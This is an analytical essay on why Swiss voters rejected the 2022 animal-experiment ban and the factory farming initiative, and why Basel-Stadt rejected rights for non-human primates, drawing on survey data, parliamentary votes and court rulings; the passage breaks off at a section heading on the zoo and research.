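A separate initiative to ban imports of foie gras, the fattened liver of force-fed ducks and geese, was before the Council of States in summer 2026, according to the Schweizer Parlament. The chamber's agenda for 19 June also included an initiative to restrict fireworks, whose noise frightens animals and disturbs people (Schweizer Parlament, 2026). After voters rejected a ban on animal testing in February 2022, the campaign's co-chair, Renato Werndli, said campaigners would meet the next day to plan another initiative, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject ban on animal testing*.

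## Why did Swiss voters reject a ban on animal and human experiments in February 2022?

On 13 February 2022, 79.1 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on experiments on animals and humans. Every canton voted No, and turnout was 44.2 per cent. Most No voters thought researchers still needed animals and already used as few as possible. But the proposal also covered research on human volunteers and the import of medicines, so the result is a poor guide to how the same people would judge a narrower limit.

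### The text on the ballot

The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Ja zum Tier- und Menschenversuchsverbot»* (2021) sets out the amendment, which would have banned all animal and human experiments. It would have classed animal experiments as cruelty and the worst of them as crimes. It would also have banned trade in, and imports of, any product still being tested on animals. Products already on sale could have stayed on the market if all such testing had stopped. New products could have gone on sale only once there was an officially recognised way to check their safety without animals. Research without animals would have received at least as much public money as animal research had received before.

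In its report to parliament, *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Ja zum Tier- und Menschenversuchsverbot»* (2019), the Federal Council called the ban unconditional and objected that it left almost no room for weighing harms against benefits. "Unconditional" is slightly too strong, because the text allowed the "first use" of a promising treatment if it was overwhelmingly in the interest of the person or animal receiving it. A doctor could perhaps have tried a new drug on a dying patient, but nobody could have tested one on a mouse or a healthy volunteer for the benefit of others.

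The clause on human research was the hardest to interpret. The text did not define "human experiments", and the Federal Council warned that the term might cover psychology, sociology and sports science. The initiative would also have deleted the constitution's special safeguards for research on people who cannot consent but kept the general rule on informed consent, which would have had little purpose if all research on humans had stopped. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which funds research with public money, said the ban would also end studies of how best to keep farm animals and pets.

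The trade ban would have affected much more than laboratories. The Federal Council gave the example of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, which are often coated with a drug. Customs officers might also have had to find out whether the dye in an imported household article had been tested on animals. The association behind the initiative, IG Tierversuchsverbots-Initiative CH, assured voters that the ban would not affect existing, fully tested products. But if a foreign company used animals to test an improved version of an existing medicine, Switzerland could have imported only the old version, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the federal chemicals office, Anmeldestelle Chemikalien. The company might then have stopped making the old version, since the Swiss market is too small to sustain it.

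### Why the main animal organisations did not support it

A committee from eastern Switzerland with no party ties launched the initiative in 2017 and collected 123,640 valid signatures. About 80 organisations and companies backed it, and a few Social Democrats and Greens also supported it, according to gfs.bern. But the tiny Swiss Democrats were the only party to recommend a Yes, and only smaller animal protection groups joined them (Stahl 2023, *Allgemeines Tier- und Menschenversuchsverbot scheitert deutlich*).

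Swiss Animal Protection, which had sponsored the milder initiative of 1992, opposed the 2022 initiative. Its director, Heinz Lienhard, said the initiative went too far, according to Ehrensperger, Flückiger and colleagues (2023) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. The Stiftung für das Tier im Recht (2022), an animal law foundation, took neither side, although it considered stressful experiments on animals ethically highly questionable. The University of Fribourg's *Animal experiments under discussion* (2022) reports that the animal ethicist Matthias Eggel found the way the initiative combined many different points problematic.

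These organisations weren't defending current practice. Four months after the vote, Swiss Animal Protection (Schweizer Tierschutz STS, 2022) demanded a large cut in surplus laboratory animals. It pointed out that Swiss facilities bred or imported more than twice as many animals as scientists used in experiments.

The National Council rejected the initiative by 195 to 0, and the Council of States by 42 to 0 with two abstentions. But many members of the National Council wanted to offer voters an alternative. Ehrensperger and colleagues report that a motion to draft an indirect counter-proposal to reduce animal experiments failed by 106 votes to 85. Another such motion lost by 110 to 81, and one for a direct counter-proposal lost by 139 to 44. In 2019 the National Council had also rejected a ban on the most painful experiments, by 114 to 60.

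The health minister, Alain Berset, suggested that a new 20-million-franc research programme on the three Rs could count as an indirect counter-proposal. But the programme gave voters no extra choice, because it was going ahead however they voted.

### A quiet campaign

The media paid this initiative far less attention than most others, and Stahl reports that the coverage was negative in every outlet studied. Scientists featured more than the initiative's committee, and spoke more as people whose work was under threat than as neutral experts. Most of the few newspaper advertisements urged a No vote, with slogans such as "Ban medicines?"

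The campaign for the Tierversuchsverbots-Initiative argued that animals suffered needlessly because results in animals could not be transferred to humans, and its leaflet claimed that proven alternatives already existed. Opponents replied that there was often no substitute for a living organism. They warned that research would move abroad and that Switzerland would end up with two-class medicine, in which only people who could afford to travel would get the newest treatments.

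The campaign had few undecided voters to win over. In the VOX survey, 71 per cent of voters said their choice had been clear from the start, 23 per cent decided during the campaign and 5 per cent decided at the last moment. Voters rated the initiative's personal importance at 5.6 out of 10, the lowest of the four proposals on the ballot that day.

Eighty-nine per cent found it easy to understand what the vote was about. This is surprising, because even the Federal Council could not fully work out what the text meant, so most people were probably thinking of its main idea, an end to animal experiments. The official online summary, the Swiss federal government's *Popular initiative “Yes to the ban on animal and human experiments”*, had only one short sentence on banning experiments on humans.

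Support was highest in Italian-speaking Switzerland, at 31 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the German- and French-speaking regions. Only one municipality in the country, Santa Maria in the Calanca valley, voted Yes.

### Reasons in voters' own words

When gfs.bern asked Yes voters for their main reason, 49 per cent first gave one related to animal protection. Most of them simply said that animals needed protection (27 per cent of Yes voters) or that experiments on them were unethical (10 per cent). Only 8 per cent first said that animals feel or suffer as humans do, and only 10 per cent gave this reason at all. Another 15 per cent first objected to the research itself, for example because they thought science could do without animals.

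Yes voters outside the 8 per cent may also have cared about suffering, since someone who writes "protect the animals" on a questionnaire presumably believes that animals can be hurt. After the 2018 vote on cow horns, too, few Yes voters mentioned pain.

gfs.bern grouped No voters by the first reason they gave. It put 28 per cent under protecting Swiss research, where the most common reason was that experiments are essential, and 21 per cent under securing medical care. But the medical care group includes 8 per cent of No voters who said that animals and people already had good protection, which is an argument about regulation. The other 13 per cent mentioned medicines or saving lives.

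These answers make it hard to tell how many people objected to the breadth of the text. Two per cent of No voters gave problems with imports or exports as their first reason. The published list has no category for the human research clause or for the complaint that the initiative went too far. Such answers may have been counted among the 18 per cent that were general remarks, such as "bad proposal". Many other No voters gave no reason.

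### Six arguments put to both camps

The table gives the percentages who agreed with the survey's set arguments, and the last column shows the difference between the camps in percentage points.

| Argument | All voters | Yes voters | No voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the ban** | | | | |
| Researchers can also get their results without making animals or people suffer | 40 | 79 | 28 | 51 |
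| Humans may not simply decide over the lives of other creatures | 46 | 75 | 37 | 38 |
| Animal tests cannot guarantee that a drug is safe, so we may as well drop them | 23 | 65 | 11 | 54 |
| **Against the ban** | | | | |
| Researchers would have to work abroad, which is bad for Swiss research | 71 | 32 | 82 | 50 |
| Experiments are already limited to what new medical treatments absolutely require | 71 | 34 | 83 | 49 |
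| The ban would lead to two-class medicine | 49 | 18 | 58 | 40 |

Yes and No voters disagreed most about drug safety, and 81 per cent of No voters rejected the argument for the ban on this point. Some of them may still have accepted that animal tests do not guarantee safety, because the argument combined that fact with a conclusion they could reject separately.

Yes and No voters differed least on the argument that humans may not simply decide over other creatures' lives. Thirty-seven per cent of No voters agreed with it. Since No voters outnumbered Yes voters by almost four to one, about two-thirds of the voters who agreed with it voted against the ban. Some may have taken "simply" to mean that humans may decide if they have a good enough reason. Others may have held the principle but thought medicine more important.

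So the two sides seem to have disagreed more about facts than about morality, particularly about whether science requires animal experiments. But some of these beliefs may be rationalisations, since a person who wants new medicines but dislikes animal suffering has a motive to believe that every experiment is necessary.

Among No voters, 83 per cent agreed that experiments are already limited to what new treatments require. That statement was also generous to researchers, since more than 60 per cent of Swiss procedures in 2020 were for basic biology, Swissinfo reports, and nobody can be sure which of those will lead to a treatment. In Britain in 2018, only 23 per cent of people picked a similar statement from a list as true. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, and Swiss voters had just heard their government make this point. Still, many No voters seem to have accepted experiments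 on the condition that they are limited in this way, and to have believed that they already were.

### Trust in science and in animal organisations

Among voters with little or no trust in science, 42 per cent voted Yes, compared with 17 per cent of those with very high trust. The low-trust group contained only 133 people, so the true figure could be from about 34 to 50 per cent. The group was also too small to account for most of the Yes vote. Judging by group sizes, the survey found roughly three times as many Yes voters with very high trust in science as with little or no trust.

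Trust in animal protection organisations was more closely related to the vote. Forty-two per cent of people with very high trust in them voted Yes, compared with 8 per cent of those with little trust. Most people with very high trust still voted No, as Swiss Animal Protection had recommended.

Support for the ban also varied with politics. Thirty-nine per cent of voters on the far left supported it, compared with 36 per cent of Green sympathisers and 11 per cent of voters on the far right. Women were only slightly more favourable than men, at 23 to 19 per cent, and support did not differ significantly by age or education. Among people with household incomes of up to 3,000 francs a month, 44 per cent were in favour, but the sample included only 80 of them.

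### How the two sides explained the result

Renato Werndli, who co-chaired the initiative committee, gave two explanations for the defeat. He could not understand why people did not have more empathy for animals, and he said of the campaign's scientific case that "they didn't believe us". The survey supports his second explanation better, because only 28 per cent of No voters accepted that researchers could get their results without suffering, while a larger share agreed with the campaign's moral principle.

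That disbelief was not unreasonable. When the same campaigners launched a new initiative in 2024, they claimed that about 95 per cent of drugs found suitable in animal experiments do not work in humans. Even if this is right, the figure excludes substances that animal tests had already shown to be dangerous. To judge whether the tests are useful, a voter would need to know how many harmful drugs they keep from patients and how well other methods would do this.

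Opponents of the ban saw the result as support for research. René Buholzer, who heads the pharmaceutical lobby group Interpharma, said it showed that the Swiss recognised that research is central to health and prosperity, according to DW's *Swiss overwhelmingly reject ban on animal testing* (2022). Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, noted in *Swiss overwhelmingly reject anti-animal research legislation* (2022) that opposition was higher than in any of the three earlier votes, and praised Swiss scientists for their efforts during the campaign.

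gfs.bern also put health first. On the same day, 56.6 per cent of voters approved a ban on tobacco advertising that reaches children, and gfs.bern concluded that the public had twice voted for health. The tobacco result does at least make it less likely that people were simply protecting a large Swiss industry. But health was not the most common reason that No voters gave for rejecting the ban on experiments, and the warning about two-class medicine was the least popular of the three arguments against it.

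Crettaz von Roten (2022), who studies public attitudes to science at the University of Lausanne, is more cautious. In *Initiative against animal and human experimentation*, she calls the result "largely contextual". She argues that the authorities and parties were united against the initiative, and that many scientists attacked it while few people or organisations were available to defend it in public. She also did not find uncritical faith in science. In a spring 2021 survey of 1,083 people in Switzerland, 56 per cent disagreed that there should be no limit to what science may investigate, and 51 per cent said they could no longer trust scientists on controversial issues because of industry money.

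### What an all-or-nothing vote cannot show

Voters had to accept the whole initiative or keep the existing law, which left no good option for those who agreed with only part of it. A voter might have opposed animal experiments but wanted new medicines to remain available, or wanted to ban painful experiments on monkeys but not cancer research on mice. Another might have cared about animals but seen no reason to stop psychologists from studying willing adults. The VOX survey did not measure how such voters would have voted on a different text.

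Some evidence suggests that a narrower text would have done better. The 1992 initiative, which would only have restricted experiments, did far better than the outright bans. Crettaz von Roten cites a 2010 survey in which 59 per cent of people in Switzerland accepted experiments on mice, but only 35 per cent accepted them on monkeys and dogs. She suggests that future initiatives might cover only primates, or only experiments that cause moderate or severe suffering. She thinks their success would depend on the parties' positions, the other issues on the ballot and trust in science. She doesn't treat the vote on primates held the same day in the canton of Basel-Stadt as a test of a moderate proposal, because she considers it as extreme as the national ban.

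In a poll published a year after the vote, 71 per cent of respondents in Switzerland said that more should be done to speed up the complete replacement of animal experiments, according to Schweizer Tierschutz STS's *Tierversuche* (2023). Eurogroup for Animals, a federation of animal protection organisations, commissioned the poll. The finding is compatible with the referendum result, because a person can want alternatives sooner and still oppose banning experiments before those alternatives exist. Agreeing also didn't require respondents to give anything up. Parliament has since moved in this direction, with a National Council committee presenting a draft law in February 2026 to provide more money and incentives for research on the three Rs, according to the WBK-N's *Mehr Ressourcen und Anreize für die 3R-Forschung* (2026).

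Swiss voters are due to decide on a somewhat narrower ban. In November 2024 the group behind the 2022 initiative submitted a new one, which it calls "much more moderate", according to Swissinfo's *Campaigners make another attempt to ban animal testing in Switzerland*. The new initiative leaves out the bans on human research and on imports. It would immediately end the most severe experiments and those for basic research and education, and would end all others within seven years. The Federal Council again recommends rejecting the initiative without a counter-proposal, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government rejects initiative against animal testing*.

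The new text would still immediately end most current animal use. Only 5 per cent of the animals used in 2024 were in the most severe category, but about 62 per cent were used in basic research, according to *Nein zur Tierversuchsverbotsinitiative*, a draft by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse.

Dropping the import ban also makes the initiative easier to attack on animal welfare grounds. Patients could still get medicines tested on animals abroad, so opponents can argue that Switzerland would only be moving the suffering to other countries. *Animal experiments*, from the research funder SNSF, warns that tests could move to countries with much weaker welfare rules. The 2022 text met that objection by banning such imports, but the ban could have denied Swiss patients new medicines. If the new initiative wins much more than 21 per cent, the import and human research clauses will be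 a likely reason for the difference, though other changes over four or more years will make it hard to be sure.

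## Why did Swiss voters reject the factory farming initiative in September 2022?

Seven months after rejecting a ban on animal experiments, Swiss voters also rejected a ban on factory farming. On 25 September 2022, 62.9 per cent voted No on a turnout of 52.3 per cent, and only the canton of Basel-Stadt voted Yes, according to the Chancellerie fédérale's *Votation no 658* (2022). No voters most often explained their vote by saying that the existing rules were good enough. Yet about half of them agreed that barns holding thousands of animals were unworthy of Swiss farming, although Swiss law allows farms of that size.

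### What the initiative would have changed

Sentience Politics, a group that opposes discrimination against animals based on species, launched the initiative in 2018 and submitted 106,125 valid signatures the next year. The new constitutional article would have protected the dignity of farm animals, including an entitlement not to live in factory farming. It defined factory farming as industrial production that aims to obtain animal products as efficiently as possible and systematically violates animal welfare (Stucki 2022, *Klimaschutz geht durch den Magen*).

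The initiative would have required Parliament to set rules on housing, care, outdoor access, slaughter and the number of animals kept together in a barn, at least as strict as the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the association of Swiss organic farmers. The Parlamentsbibliothek's *Keine Massentierhaltung in der Schweiz (Massentierhaltungsinitiative)* (2022) notes that those standards exceed the legal minimum on housing and outdoor access and limit the size of poultry flocks. Pigs, for example, would have gained more space, bedding and outdoor access, according to Ziehli (2022) in the political chronicle Année Politique Suisse. The law required neither bedding nor outdoor access on conventional farms.

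Farms would have had up to 25 years to adapt. If parliament had not passed a law within three years, the Federal Council would have issued temporary rules, according to the signature sheet in LSCV's *Non à l’élevage intensif en Suisse* (2018). Imported animals and animal products would have had to meet rules in line with the new article, to protect Swiss farmers from cheaper competition from factory farms abroad. The government objected that the import rules would break trade agreements and require costly inspections of foreign farms.

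The two sides described the size of the change differently. Federal officials expected about 3,000 farms to have to adapt, according to Schweizer Bauer's *Wie wird die Massentierhaltungs-Initiative abschneiden* (2022), and a leaflet from the Yes campaign stressed that most farms would not be affected. Opponents in the National Council said that keeping production at its current level would take 1,600 new barns for laying hens and their chicks, and more than 20,000 mobile barns for chickens raised for meat. Both claims could be true, because a few farms can hold many chickens.

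### The milder text that parliament refused

The Federal Council opposed the initiative but wanted to offer voters a direct counter-proposal. The counter-proposal covered the welfare of all animals, not only those on farms. It would have given farm animals regular outdoor access and pigs bedding to lie on, and required slaughterers to avoid pain and fear as far as was reasonable. It left out the initiative's Bio Suisse standards and import rules. Fifteen cantons and the cantonal vets supported it during the consultation.

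The farmers' union rejected the counter-proposal because it considered the existing law sufficient. In parliament, opponents added that it would burden Swiss farmers but not their foreign competitors and would raise ammonia emissions by about 2.2 per cent. The National Council refused to consider it by 107 votes to 81, and the Council of States by 30 to 14. The National Council also voted down a plan for an indirect counter-proposal, although the Swiss veterinary society and the supermarket chains Coop, Denner and Migros supported one.

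As in February, voters therefore had no milder option, even if they wanted bedding for pigs but not organic standards for imported sausages. The government had also wanted stricter minimum standards in 2021, but it had to follow parliament in recommending a No. Its online summary of the vote, *Factory Farming Initiative*, described Swiss animal protection law as "amongst the strictest in the world".

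### Does factory farming exist in Switzerland?

Stucki, a legal scholar who favoured the initiative, observed shortly before the vote that hardly anyone openly defended factory farming. The dispute was over whether Switzerland had any. The farmers' union had said there was none as soon as Sentience Politics announced that it had enough signatures.

The initiative's definition of factory farming helped its opponents. It covered only farms that systematically violated animal welfare, and the Federal Council replied that the law already prohibited this. Supporters pointed out that Swiss law lets one farm keep up to 27,000 broilers, 18,000 laying hens, 1,500 fattening pigs or 300 fattening calves. Opponents answered that these limits were low by international standards, and that welfare depends on how each animal lives rather than on how many animals the farm keeps.

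Size is an imperfect guide to welfare, but supporters also had evidence about how the animals lived. In parliament, Regula Rytz said that only 7 per cent of broilers ever saw the sun, and Adèle Thorens Goumaz said that half of all pigs never did. Roberto Zanetti cited a University of Bern study that found multiple breastbone fractures in 97 per cent of laying hens, probably because they lay too many eggs. Reye (2022) reported that a 40-gram chick grows into a two-kilogram broiler in five weeks.

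Opponents of the initiative said that most farms took part in voluntary welfare schemes, such as one that pays for regular outdoor access. The initiative's campaign claimed that only about one animal in eight got outside regularly. Both claims could be true because opponents were counting farms rather than animals, so a farm with 20 cows counted as much as one with 20,000 chickens.

Few people disputed that Swiss law was strict compared with other countries' laws, but a comparatively strict law can still allow a hen to live with broken bones. Whether the law is strict enough depends partly on evidence about the animals and partly on a judgment about what people owe them.

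### How the early majority disappeared

The initiative lost its majority in the final weeks of the campaign. In a poll that the media company Tamedia published on 10 August, 55 per cent supported it. By 24 and 25 August, 48 per cent supported it and 49 per cent opposed it, according to Schweizer Bauer's *Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022). Polls for the public broadcaster showed a similar shift. The *1st SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (gfs.bern, 2022) reports that the initiative would have passed on 8 August, but the *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (Schena, 2022) reports a narrow majority against it on 4 September. In the referendum on 25 September, 37.1 per cent voted for it.

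The 18-point fall in support is hard to reconcile with what voters said afterwards. Golder, Mousson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,112 citizens for *VOX-Analyse September 2022*. Among those who had voted, 71 per cent said their choice had been clear from the start and 28 per cent said they had decided later. To produce the fall, nearly two-thirds of these late deciders would have had to switch from Yes to No, with nobody switching the other way. Some people probably forgot that they had changed their minds, and the early poll may have overstated support among those who eventually voted. Turnout was 70 per cent among people aged 70 and over, the age group least favourable to the initiative, but only 40 per cent among those under 30.

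Schweizer Bauer, a farming newspaper, and *Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022), a statement by VIER PFOTEN, an animal charity that backed the initiative, both called the decline in support typical of popular initiatives. The cow horn initiative had also lost an early majority. But the pattern still needs an explanation. Early polls mostly measure whether people like an initiative's aim, and during the campaign they learn what it might cost and who opposes it. Falling support is therefore compatible with every other explanation of the result.

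One explanation is campaign money. Swissinfo reports that on the day of the vote, Philipp Ryf, who co-led the Yes campaign, pointed to the opponents' large budget. In a later review, published online by Peter, the co-president of Sentience Politics, Ryf wrote that the opponents had significantly more resources than the Yes campaign. The review gives no amounts. Stahl (2023) confirms in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert* that No advertisements dominated the newspapers.

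The farmers' union (SBV) was also well organised. In May, it was asking farms to hang up campaign flags (SBV, 2022). After the first Tamedia poll, Swissmilk's *Tierhaltungsinitiative* (2022) urged every branch of farming to make its case immediately and forcefully. The union had also formed an alliance with business associations. They opposed the initiative, and the union publicly supported the pension and tax reforms they favoured, which were on the same ballot.

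News coverage was more favourable to the initiative than the advertisements were. *Abstimmungsmonitor September 2022* (fög, 2022), an analysis by a University of Zurich research centre, examined 274 articles and broadcasts. The initiative scored +9, which is the percentage of items that were positive about it minus the percentage that were negative. The proposed ban on animal experiments had scored −40. It attracted few advertisements and still lost by a wider margin, so an initiative can fail badly without an expensive campaign against it. Campaign spending may have made the September defeat larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

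Activists also released secretly filmed footage of a pig farm in July and of poultry and pigs in September. The September videos greatly increased media attention, and journalists contrasted them with supermarket advertising, but support kept falling. In the 2013 British dialogue, an undercover film had turned many participants against animal research within an afternoon, but they watched it together and could not visit a laboratory. Swiss viewers also saw reports in which farmers from both sides showed their barns and said their animals were well, so anyone who trusted those farmers could dismiss the secret footage as exceptional.

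### Politics, sex and trust

Voters divided along political lines much more sharply than they had in February over the ban on animal experiments. In September, 86 per cent of voters on the far left and 6 per cent on the far right voted Yes, compared with 39 and 11 per cent in February. The large parties had all opposed the February initiative, but in September the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Green Liberals recommended a Yes, while the Centre, the liberal FDP and the SVP recommended a No. Green Liberal sympathisers split 50 to 50 despite their party's recommendation.

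Forty-four per cent of women voted Yes, compared with 30 per cent of men. The initiative won 48 per cent in urban areas and 29 per cent in rural ones. Ziehli (2023), whom Stahl cites, links both gaps to diet, since men and rural people eat more meat on average. Heavy meat eaters had more to lose from higher prices, but the published VOX results do not break the vote down by diet, and rural people are also more likely to know a farmer and to vote for right-wing parties.

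Voters who trusted farmers more were more likely to vote No. Among those with very high trust in farmers, 15 per cent voted Yes, compared with 63 per cent of those with little trust. The reverse was true of trust in animal protection organisations, where 64 per cent of voters with very high trust voted Yes, compared with 11 per cent of those with low trust. Swiss Animal Protection backed this initiative but had opposed the one in February, when only 42 per cent of voters with very high trust in such organisations voted Yes. Many of these voters may have followed the organisations' advice both times, though they may simply have preferred the second proposal.

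Martin Rufer, the director of the farmers' union, called the result a vote of confidence in Swiss farming. Ryf concluded that the Yes side had found credible supporters from agriculture too late, and that future campaigns would need farmers' support because the surveys after the vote showed that farm policy could not change without it. Bio Suisse and the small farmers' association had both recommended a Yes, but the public heard most farmers and the largest farming organisation argue for a No.

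### What voters said and believed

In the VOX survey, 41 per cent of Yes voters, giving reasons in their own words, first named animal welfare, protection or suffering. These were a single category, so it is unclear how many had suffering in mind. Another 9 per cent first mentioned changing what people buy and eat, and 7 per cent first mentioned the climate or the environment.

Golder and colleagues put 45 per cent of No voters' first reasons under the heading that existing rules suffice, which covers several different objections. Twenty-one per cent of No voters said that animals already had enough protection, 13 per cent that there were enough rules and regulations, and 8 per cent that the initiative was impossible to carry out. Voters who thought there were enough regulations had not necessarily formed a view on how farm animals live.

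A further 17 per cent of No voters gave a first reason related to higher prices. Only 5 per cent first mentioned food prices for consumers. Eight per cent were worried about imports or Swiss people shopping across the border, and 3 per cent about farmers' costs.

The survey also asked respondents whether they agreed with six prewritten arguments. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each one and the difference between Yes and No voters in percentage points.

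| Argument | All voters | Yes voters | No voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the initiative** | | | | |
| Factory-like barns, with up to 27,000 chickens or 1,500 pigs, are unworthy of Swiss farming | 64 | 91 | 48 | 43 |
| Factory farming endangers the health of people and animals | 64 | 91 | 48 | 43 |
| The present law does not do enough to protect animals' welfare and dignity | 44 | 84 | 20 | 64 |
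| **Against the initiative** | | | | |
| The new standard would raise food prices at consumers' expense | 71 | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Labels already offer enough products of this standard | 61 | 24 | 83 | 59 |
| Swiss law is among the world's strictest and needs no tightening | 59 | 14 | 87 | 73 |

Yes and No voters disagreed most about the law and least about prices, because nearly two-thirds of Yes voters also expected food to cost more.

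### A mistaken belief or a convenient one?

These answers suggest that many No voters accepted the campaign's moral claim that such barns are wrong but rejected its factual claim that Swiss law permits bad treatment. Forty-eight per cent of No voters objected to the barns, and 71 per cent denied that the law falls short. Golder and colleagues do not report how many gave both answers, but the two figures add up to 119, so at least 19 per cent must have done so. By the same arithmetic, at least 35 per cent must have agreed both that the barns were unworthy and that the law needed no tightening, which is the last argument in the table.

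Those two answers are strange together because the law allows a farm to keep exactly the numbers mentioned in the survey. But the statement did not include this fact, which may have mattered a great deal to voters who had heard for months that factory farming existed only abroad. They could agree that Switzerland should not have such barns and see no reason to change the law. Ryf reached much the same conclusion, writing that the campaign should have shown actual farm conditions sooner and left less room for doubt.

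But this reading fits only about half of the No voters. Forty per cent of No voters rejected the statement about barns, and 11 per cent had no opinion. Some may have agreed with the farmers' union that the number of animals is irrelevant.

Another reading is that people voted No to keep food cheap and justified this, to themselves or in the survey, by saying that the law was good enough. Prices were already rising in 2022, and the No campaign emphasised them. Three-quarters of No voters expected the initiative to raise them further. Members of parliament noted that less than 2 per cent of pork met organic standards, so few shoppers were already paying for what the initiative would have made compulsory. SwissCommunity (2022) reports that most Swiss voters living abroad, who do not do their daily shopping in Switzerland, supported the initiative. But they also missed much of the campaign at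 home and may differ from residents in their politics.

Household income is the best available test of the price explanation, since higher food prices hurt poor households most. Support for the initiative did not differ significantly by income. Thirty-seven per cent of voters with incomes of up to 3,000 francs a month voted Yes, compared with 40 per cent of those with more than 11,000. This counts against price as the main cause but does not rule it out, because wealthy people can also dislike paying more for meat.

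As in February, the VOX answers don't show whether voters sincerely believed the reasons they gave or were rationalising their vote. Party loyalty could also explain the answers. Many voters may have taken their side from a party or from farmers they trusted, and adopted that side's view of the law as well. The sharp political divide supports this, because left-wing and right-wing voters live under the same law and can look up the same limits on herd sizes.

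The most likely explanation combines these causes. Most voters could not check conditions inside the barns, so they relied on people they trusted. The claim that the law was strict enough appealed to them because it let them care about animals without paying more or changing anything. Fear of higher prices probably made some people more willing to believe it. A survey could have tested this explanation by telling half its respondents that Swiss farms may keep 27,000 broilers, then asking all of them whether the law was strict enough. It could also have asked No voters whether they would accept the higher standards if food prices stayed the same.

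In the review, Ryf asks whether a shorter list of demands would have won more support, but does not discuss prices. The initiative did give opponents several provisions to attack, including the import rules and the proposal to name a private label in the constitution.

After the vote, the Comité national contre l'initiative sur l'élevage intensif (2022) said that the result confirmed the high level of animal welfare in Switzerland, and that sales of organic and other animal-friendly products would rise significantly if everyone who had voted Yes bought them. Since 83 per cent of No voters thought that labels already offered enough choice, many of them may have meant that anyone who wanted better conditions for animals could pay for them. Those conditions would then depend on what shoppers buy, which does not always match how they vote.

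## Why did Basel-Stadt refuse fundamental rights to non-human primates?

On 13 February 2022, voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt rejected fundamental rights for non-human primates by 38,150 votes to 12,895, with 74.7 per cent voting No on a turnout of 51 per cent, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022). Switzerland rejected the ban on animal experiments the same day. Seven months later, Basel-Stadt was the only canton to accept the factory farming initiative.

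No survey of voters' reasons in the primate vote seems to exist. gfs.bern's VOX survey after that voting day covered the national proposals. Any explanation must therefore rest on the campaign and on how the canton voted on other questions about animals.

### The clause and whom it would have bound

In 2016, Sentience Politics, which later launched the factory farming initiative, began collecting signatures to add one line to the list of fundamental rights in the cantonal constitution. The line would guarantee "the right of non-human primates to life and to bodily and mental integrity" (Sentience Politics' translation). There are 300 to 500 non-human primate species, from gorillas to marmosets and lemurs. The campaigners did not ask for other human rights. According to *Fundamental rights for primates?* (Steiner, 2021), they thought it would be absurd to give an ape freedom of expression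 or religion.

Fundamental rights mainly protect their holder against the state. The clause would have bound the canton, its municipalities and public bodies such as the university and the public hospitals, none of which kept primates. The only places in the canton with primates were Basel Zoo and a small animal park, Lange Erlen, according to the official voting booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022). The zoo belongs to a private company. The campaigners put the number of primates at about 150, and the clause would not have directly protected any of them.

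The initiative could still have had an effect later. *TIR supports the people’s initiative “Basic Rights for Primates”* (2022), from the animal law foundation Tier im Recht, argued that the university might one day decide to experiment on monkeys. The foundation had stayed neutral on the national ban but recommended a Yes to primate rights.

### The court case

In *The Swiss Primate Case*, Blattner and Fasel (2021) describe the three-year legal dispute that preceded the vote. They disclose that they helped draft the initiative and advised its supporters in court.

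The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid in January 2018, on the advice of the cantonal government, the Regierungsrat. The government had argued mainly that federal civil law recognises only humans and organisations as holders of rights, and that the constitution leaves animal protection to the federal government.

Three voters appealed, and in January 2019 the canton's constitutional court decided in their favour. It held that cantons may "expand the circle of rights holders beyond the anthropological barrier", meaning that they can give rights to non-humans. Glaser and Lehner (2019), in *AppGer BS VG.2018.1*, explain that civil law was no obstacle because it governs dealings between private parties, whereas the initiative concerned the canton's own conduct. They compare this with the voting age, which a canton may set at 16 even though civil law makes people adults at 18.

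Federal animal protection law was a more serious obstacle. Because it fully regulates how private parties treat animals, the canton could impose stricter rules only on its own bodies, not on a zoo or a drug company. The initiative survived because it was read as applying only to those bodies.

Six members of the cantonal parliament's governing office then appealed as private citizens, and the Federal Supreme Court dismissed their case on 16 September 2020. Cantons may grant more protection than the Federal Constitution guarantees, according to Bundesgericht's *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020). The judges found the initiative unusual but lawful because it would create special rights for primates rather than extend human rights to them.

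They also criticised the campaigners because the signature sheet had mentioned several hundred primates in private laboratories and the zoo without explaining that the clause would mainly bind the state. Some of the 3,080 people who signed may have thought they were protecting those animals. The court trusted voters to understand this limit once the authorities had explained it. Glaser (2021), in *BGer 1C_105/2019*, welcomed this trust but thought it inconsistent with an earlier case about school textbooks, in which the court had held an initiative's stated reasons against it.

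The ruling put the proposal on the ballot but also gave opponents one of their best arguments, that a Yes vote would not help any primate then living in Basel.

### Primate minds and human dignity

The initiative's supporters wrote in the voting booklet that other primates have families, friendships and a culture, are aware of themselves, remember the past and plan for the future. According to Swissinfo's *Voters decline to give limited rights to non-human primates*, they also stressed that primates are highly sensitive to pain and grieve for their dead. They argued that animal protection law does not protect primates enough, because it also regulates how people may use, injure and kill them.

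Blattner and Fasel acknowledge two objections to basing rights on mental capacities. Some critics ask what would then protect humans with severe cognitive impairments, and others object that only the animals most like us would gain rights. *Fundamental Rights for Primates* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016), the campaign's policy paper, partly avoids both problems by starting from an animal's interest in living and remaining unharmed. But many other animals share that interest. Blattner told Steiner that pigs "also want to live and not feel pain."

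The cantonal government (Regierungsrat) argued for a No vote in *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Grundrechte für Primaten»* (2021). It predicted that the campaigners would go on to demand rights for other animals, and said that their reasoning led to rights for all animals. It also argued that basing rights on a being's qualities rather than on being human would make people's own rights less secure. Glaser and Lehner take the worry about weakening human rights seriously, but think that a separate right for primates keeps the two kinds of rights apart. In *Primatismus*, Renninger and Buch objected instead that Swiss law already protected the welfare and dignity of all animals and that the initiative departed from that tradition.

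### Fears for the zoo and for research

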